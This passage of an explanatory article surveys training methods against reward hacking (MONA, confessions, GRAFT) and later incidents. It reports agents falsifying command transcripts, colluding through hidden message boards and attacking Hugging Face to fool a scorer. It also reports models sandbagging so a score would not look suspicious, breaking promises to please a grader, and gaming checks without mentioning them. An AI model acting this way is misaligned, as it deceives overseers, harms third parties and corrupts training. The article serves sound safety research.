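The main drawback of decoupled approval is how much of the supervisor's time it takes. In the experiment, a network already trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. People may also find it harder to judge an action the agent never carries out, because they don't see what follows.

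The proof no longer applies if tampering raises some scores more than others. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering, perhaps because it persuades the supervisor that tampering is fine. Tampering then scores 5 on average and working scores 1, so training reinforces tampering. If the agent tampered less than a tenth of the time, working would still score higher. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that the protection could hold when such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it.

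In the programming task, decoupling could help if the model alters the channel carrying its scores, but not if it describes opening the leaked file as routine research, because then the supervisor's own opinion would be wrong.

### Rewarding a step without waiting for its results

In REALab, agents trained on approval of each action tampered with the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple, but didn't seek them out. Because they were trained only on current approval, they had no reason to create later opportunities to tamper. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models.

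MONA splits each rollout into steps and trains on each step as if it were a whole episode, so later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. The reward for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to.

Suppose a model can begin the programming task by reading the specification or by opening the leaked file. The overseer thinks the file might be useful but prefers that the model read the specification.

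| First step | Overseer's forecast | Average reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Reward for the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Open the leaked file | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours opening the file because copying from it earns reward in a later step. MONA favours reading the specification, even though the overseer hasn't recognised the file as a leak. But if the file is already open, copying from it earns the full reward within one step, and MONA does not discourage that.

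Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same feedback as for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the programming environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on the model's own tests.

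After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

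The loan environment tested for hidden use of information. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

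The ordinary model scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

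The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the ordinary model to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it. The experiment is better evidence that later rewards can shape an earlier text in ways a monitor can't see.

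The remaining environment was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Agents given ordinary training learned to block the camera, and agents trained with MONA didn't. MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so its success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

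### What the overseer must not know

MONA stops working if the forecast depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by whether a frozen model made the right decision after reading it. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the right decision, and nationality affected decisions again.

MONA needs an overseer who judges whether a plan makes sense. This rules out a popular source of step scores, the PRMs trained on sampled labels described earlier. Those PRMs learn how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step, so they would give a high score to opening the leaked file, even if training considered only one step at a time.

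A more capable overseer can also cause problems. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market in which traders forecast the reward that a loan summary will lead to. The traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The developer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They prove that MONA can still match or beat an expert if the forecast equals the reward the expert would go on to earn, so it isn't limited to imitation. But they expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers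 could probably still detect and fix gaming in those systems.

MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could look at its tests while writing the program and hard-code the expected answers. Flattery in a single reply is another example. Developers can make steps shorter, but someone then has to judge more of them. A response in which a reasoning model thinks at length and submits a whole program is a single step unless developers divide it.

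The model can still earn reward by making a step look more promising than it is. Letting the model explain its step before the overseer scores it may help the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that the explanation can also make this gaming more likely.

### Paying for a confession

Another approach is to reward the model for honestly reporting when it has gamed its task. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual, and a scorer rewards the answer. The model is then instructed to report which explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

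Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model for confessing to giving it an anonymous tip line. They write, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward it earned by misbehaving.

Suppose the model has copied the program and received a reward of 1. Under a monitor penalty of 1, admitting the copying leaves it with 0, while successfully hiding it leaves it with 1. If an honest confession instead earns another 1, admitting the copying brings the total to 2, while denying it brings 1 plus the chance that the judge believes the denial. Honesty therefore brings more reward as long as the judge credits true admissions more often than false denials, even if the judge isn't very accurate.

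OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model, to confess, and then tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count properly but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look right. In its confession, it reported that it had broken the instruction.

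On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 5.5% if the model misbehaved in four-fifths of its responses, and 22% if it misbehaved in one-fifth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed cases to confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions, rather than to attempts to mislead.

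A second experiment tested whether the model would also game the confession. OpenAI used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. However, its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply.

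OpenAI's explanation is that a true account, supported by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. For example, a model that admits copying can point to the command that opened the file, which a denial would have to explain away. This advantage should shrink as models get better at predicting which false reports a judge will accept. A model could also admit a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. If the judge can't find the serious fault in the answer, it may not notice the omission.

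Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it, because the copied program still earns full reward and training still reinforces copying. If developers used confessions to reduce the reward for the answer, or discarded the rollouts in which the model confessed, they would give the model a reason to stop confessing. They can more safely use confessions to repair the task, for example by deleting the leaked file.

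Training the model to confess might also affect its ordinary work, because the same parameters produce the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this concern and proposes training honest reporting into a small set of additional parameters that stay switched off while the model answers. OpenAI describes its own results as a proof of concept, since it used relatively little computation and data.

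### Learning to cheat in neurons that developers delete

Developers can try to stop the copying by controlling where in the network the model learns it, rather than by penalising it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) test one such method, GRAFT, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons to each layer, a permanent group that developers keep after training and a disposable group that they delete. The model uses both groups while it attempts tasks, and a monitor then checks each rollout for cheating. If the monitor flags nothing, the update changes both groups. If it flags cheating, the update changes only the disposable group, at double strength. The monitor's flag does not change the reward.

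GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average. If the monitor flags the copy in the earlier group of four rollouts, which also has an honest derivation and two failures, the average of the remaining three is one-third.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Push on permanent neurons | Push on disposable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived, passes | 1 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Copied, flagged | 1 | +0.67 | 0 | +1.33 |
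| Each failure | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The doubling makes the total push towards the derivation equal to the total push towards the copy, at 1.33 each. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would get a weaker push than unflagged behaviour, and the monitor would act as a hidden reward. If the monitor misses the copy, both groups of neurons learn from it.

The researchers also sometimes train the model with the disposable neurons switched off, so that it still works after they delete those neurons. For this training, they prefer related tasks on which the model can't cheat.

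The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the test that checked the solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor flagged only replaced tests.

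| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Both groups of neurons, but no monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

Under the penalty, the model stopped replacing tests and removed the rule instead. A developer who knew only about replaced tests would have seen no cheating. Under GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never cheated afterwards. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, its success rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training.

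The cheating that the disposable neurons learned sometimes carried over to other tasks. On a set of programming problems, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with those neurons and 9.9% without them, compared with 11.5% before training. It mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers, which it could not have practised on the puzzles. But the researchers also tried five versions of the prompts that differed more from those in training. In four of them, the model with the disposable neurons cheated about as often as before training, within about 2 percentage points.

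Ward and colleagues are less sure why the permanent neurons didn't learn the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. One possible reason is that a model that already earns full reward by replacing tests has little to gain from finding another way to cheat. Another is that the disposable neurons already make cheating likely, so an undetected case changes the permanent neurons less. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect but uses an instruction instead of disposable neurons. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

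### The limits of GRAFT's tests

Six further experiments used a small model, with 135 million parameters, and simple tasks. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". A model trained with a penalty consistently said "indeed", while GRAFT nearly eliminated all the extra words. The researchers also applied a penalty to the 20% of rollouts that trained only the permanent neurons, so the GRAFT runs combined the two methods. In another task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor detected with those it missed.

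The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned by imitating recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When they instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment was a single run without reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues also note that refusing to cheat on request is not always desirable, since the model is then ignoring its user.

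GRAFT often reduces performance somewhat. Useful skills can end up in the disposable neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, the permanent neurons have no honest successes to learn from. This happened in one variant of a sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT because it made honest attempts worthwhile.

The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. They didn't test language models as monitors, or reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps.

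GRAFT also needs a monitor that catches at least some cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without one. It compared a model's internal activity on about 20 cheating solutions with its activity on matching honest ones, and used the difference to decide which updates to confine. The difference between the updates themselves was most informative, but even that wasn't precise enough to make this decision.

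### Whether looking better still pays

The designs differ in what a model can still gain by making its process look better than it was.

| Design | What the feedback scores | What looking better can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | A proposed action | Approval, if the proposal misleads the supervisor |
| MONA | Each step, by its forecast value | Approval, if the step misleads the overseer |
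| Confessions | The answer and the confession, separately | Confession reward, if the judge believes a false report |
| GRAFT | The answer alone | No reward, but undetected cheating can reach the permanent neurons |

Decoupled approval and MONA score the process, so they depend on someone who can recognise a good step. They prevent two particular ways of gaming that score, which are corrupting it through an action and setting up a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee. Neither method needs a penalty for tampering, and in REALab the supervisor didn't try to penalise it.

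Confessions keep the signals separate, so a false derivation can't raise the reward for the program. GRAFT uses the process record only to decide which neurons learn from a rollout. Neither method penalises the copy. Like Ye and colleagues' filter, GRAFT treats two identical programs differently without changing their rewards.

Concealment still has some advantage under GRAFT. The method leaves the reward alone, so detected and undetected shortcuts earn the same reward, but only undetected ones can change the part of the model that developers keep. Over many updates, this could favour hidden cheating in the final model. That didn't happen in the number puzzles, perhaps because undetected cheating stayed rare.

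The designs have not been ranked on a common test, and they address different failures, so developers may want to combine them. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others to choose which neurons learn. A model's confession could also serve as GRAFT's flag. The model would lose no reward by admitting that it copied the program, and the disposable neurons would absorb most of what it learned from copying. Neither study tried this. As with any other monitor, the permanent neurons would still learn from the cases it missed, which here would be every copy that the model failed to confess.

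## What frontier training and evaluation have shown

Most tests of these designs used small models or tasks with deliberate flaws. Evidence about the strongest models comes mainly from incidents, evaluations and developers' own reports. This evidence shows how those models behave in practice, but it rarely includes a comparison run, so it is harder to tell what caused the behaviour.

### A check that did not exist

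In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

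Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist reconstructed what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into the program.

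The agents believed that they couldn't use these flags. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained its flag in the intended way. They expected the scorer to check where the flag first appeared, so they considered an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", even if it later staged a convincing break-in.

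Hundreds of agents then worked on making an illegitimate flag look legitimate. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, more than 15% of them about manipulating transcripts. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking more for information about the scorer than for solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

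At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Where agents explained their interest, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

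As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's grader never made the check the agents were worried about. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had. In terms of the causal diagrams described earlier, the arrow from the record to the score existed only in the agents' beliefs, but that was enough to make them try to falsify the record. Leaving the process out of a score may therefore not remove the incentive to falsify the record of it, if the model has reason to think the process is being scored.

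The prospect of a check seems to have deterred the agents from simply submitting the flags, but led them to attempt a more elaborate cheat that harmed another company. The check didn't make honest agents dishonest, because without it they would probably have submitted the flags and gamed an outcome score.

The agents also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. The agents tried to falsify their command log, which is normally the more trustworthy record, but discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which they could have falsified most easily. Much of what the investigators learned about the agents' motives came from this reasoning.

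### How far the investigation reaches

The percentages describe a selected group. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for use of the agents' main message board. At least 96 contained falsified commands. If no other agents falsified anything, the share among all agents in the test would be below 1%.

Within the selected group, 7% is a minimum, because careful falsification is harder to detect than an obvious test. Agents had to set up the technique before they could hide anything, which helped the investigators because the transcript would show those steps. Some agents also tried to erase earlier entries. The investigators found no case where this worked, but they couldn't rule it out.

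They also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They read the transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

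The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, which is the most important gap for the question of process-sensitive rewards. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. The incident shows how agents acted when they expected a check on their methods, but not whether earlier process rewards had taught them to expect such checks, or whether outcome rewards had taught them to cheat.

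### Which deterrents failed

Gans and Holden use the incident to test their conditions for deterring misconduct with rare audits. They conclude that the evidence was sound, but the penalty was too small and the agents had time to study the grader in advance.

The only penalty the agents expected was disqualification. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and only a correct flag earned credit. This is the case described earlier, in which cheating is never worse than stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified expected no further penalty for cheating.

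Other agents exploited that belief. Some tried to recruit agents for experiments that could help the group but might ruin the recruit's own task. One recruiter told a "poisoned" agent that it would lose no score by taking part. The self-sacrifice that Gans found hard to explain is therefore less puzzling, because such an agent had little to lose. The theory still doesn't explain why the agent would want to help the others.

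OpenAI had fixed the grader before the agents started, so anything they learned about it could help every agent that had an impossible task. This made a large joint effort worthwhile. If OpenAI had chosen among several graders at random after each run, knowing about any one of them would have been less useful.

OpenAI controlled both conditions, so in principle it could have changed them. But a heavier penalty might not have worked as well in an evaluation as it does in the theory. A penalty changes the model directly during training, but in a test that doesn't lead to an update, it can only deter an agent that already cares about its score.

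### Caring about the score

Whether these agents gamed their scores is a separate question from whether they were reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model can game a reward without such reasoning, by repeating a trick that happened to work in training. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might notice that it could hard-code the answers to some tests but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it.

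Meinke regards the July incident as reward-seeking. He argues that training surely hadn't rewarded agents for hacking into Hugging Face, so they must have worked out that the attack might help their scores. That is plausible for the attack itself, but OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. Training may therefore have reinforced parts of the behaviour without the agents reasoning about reward.

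A reward-seeking model is a problem for process rewards as well as outcome rewards. Suppose one model keeps its promises because it treats them as binding, and another because it expects the grader to penalise broken ones. As long as both expect the grader to check, their outputs and logged actions may be identical. A process-sensitive reward would then reinforce both, even though the second might break its promises when it thought nobody was checking.

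### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, including Meinke, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whose preferences a model follows. The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact form.

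Let R be the share of programs with a feature f, such as the compact form. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using the logit gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies them by only 2.25.

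The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learns only that graders like compact lists may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models recognised that as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

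To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and training moved it towards users, so the method still detected the direction of the change.

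The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training, so the later models weren't just becoming more responsive to whatever documents they had read. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

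Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, even though using it would help complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
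|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did in the 87% case, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but hardly changed when it believed only the leadership wanted honesty. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

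These results suggest that rewarding honest conduct can work on such a model while it believes the reward is in force, but that the honesty could disappear if the model stops believing this. In one transcript, the late model recalls both preferences, decides that the grader would want the task completed, and plans to make the promise and then break it. The researchers chose that example because it was striking, so it doesn't indicate how often the model reasoned this way.

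Training a model to game its tests seems to make it more sensitive to the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to game rewards shifted by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The study can't show whether process-sensitive rewards would make reward-seeking more or less likely, because it didn't compare runs with different kinds of reward. It also measured behaviour only on programming and similar tasks. The researchers matched the length and variety of the documents for each authority, but they couldn't rule out that some other difference made the grader's preferences more persuasive.

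### No such effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce this result with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. vigji did this as a project for ARENA, a course in AI safety research, and published the code, documents and test outputs.

Two days later, Meinke wrote that models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking. The Olmo result is evidence against applying that claim to every model trained on checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which may have had far more reinforcement learning and been trained on tasks that encouraged more reasoning about graders.

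Reinforcement learning did make Olmo mention being tested more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the model did so only about 1% of the time during its initial training on text. The rate rose substantially when the model learned from example responses, collapsed when it learned from preferred and rejected pairs, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate between two 32-billion-parameter versions. Together, the two Olmo projects suggest that a model can become more likely to notice a test without becoming more likely to side with its grader.

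OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. It found that metagaming became more common during training, in games and in tests of capability and alignment. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and a model could use it to work out what its developers want. But a model that sets out to get around a safeguard has to reason about that safeguard first. OpenAI also warns that models may stop writing this reasoning down.

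### Graders that the model does not mention

Models already show signs of this gap between what they write and what they do. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at a grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please a grader without writing about one.

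Højmark and colleagues also review findings from other laboratories. Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. As with any probe, some of these detections may be errors.

The evidence for a later model, Claude Fable 5, is stronger because Anthropic intervened on the model's activations. Probes showed that the model represented easily gamed tasks differently from hard-to-game ones, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

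A case in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos shows that a model may also change its output because it expects a check. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Scorers often treat the output as evidence of how the model reached it, and here the model falsified that evidence. A single case can't show how common this behaviour is, but a reward that penalises suspiciously good results would encourage it.

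METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Højmark and colleagues also describe, found grader-directed behaviour in the model's actions. The model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. With METR's standard agent software, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. That rate depends on METR's ability to recognise cheating, so a model that hid its cheating better could have a lower rate.

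### Keeping graders away from written reasoning

Reasoning can reveal such behaviour, so some developers try not to train on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) states that Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In support of this policy, it cites the small run described earlier, in which a penalty accidentally reached the reasoning and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention more than tripled.

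Anthropic, like Google, had an accident, in which it exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Claude Mythos, a frontier model, to the model's reward function. Redwood Research criticised the exposure. The 8% figure measures how much reasoning was exposed, not the effect on the model, which would depend largely on whether the reward function penalised signs of cheating on tasks where cheating raised the reward.

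Developers may also lack the tools to notice a problem when they release a model. Cheng writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet. The benchmark measures what the model can do when asked, so the score doesn't show that the model hid anything.

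Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Leaving its reasoning unscored therefore didn't prevent gaming, though that policy is meant only to keep attempts visible. Google could count only the attempts it detected when describing them as rare.
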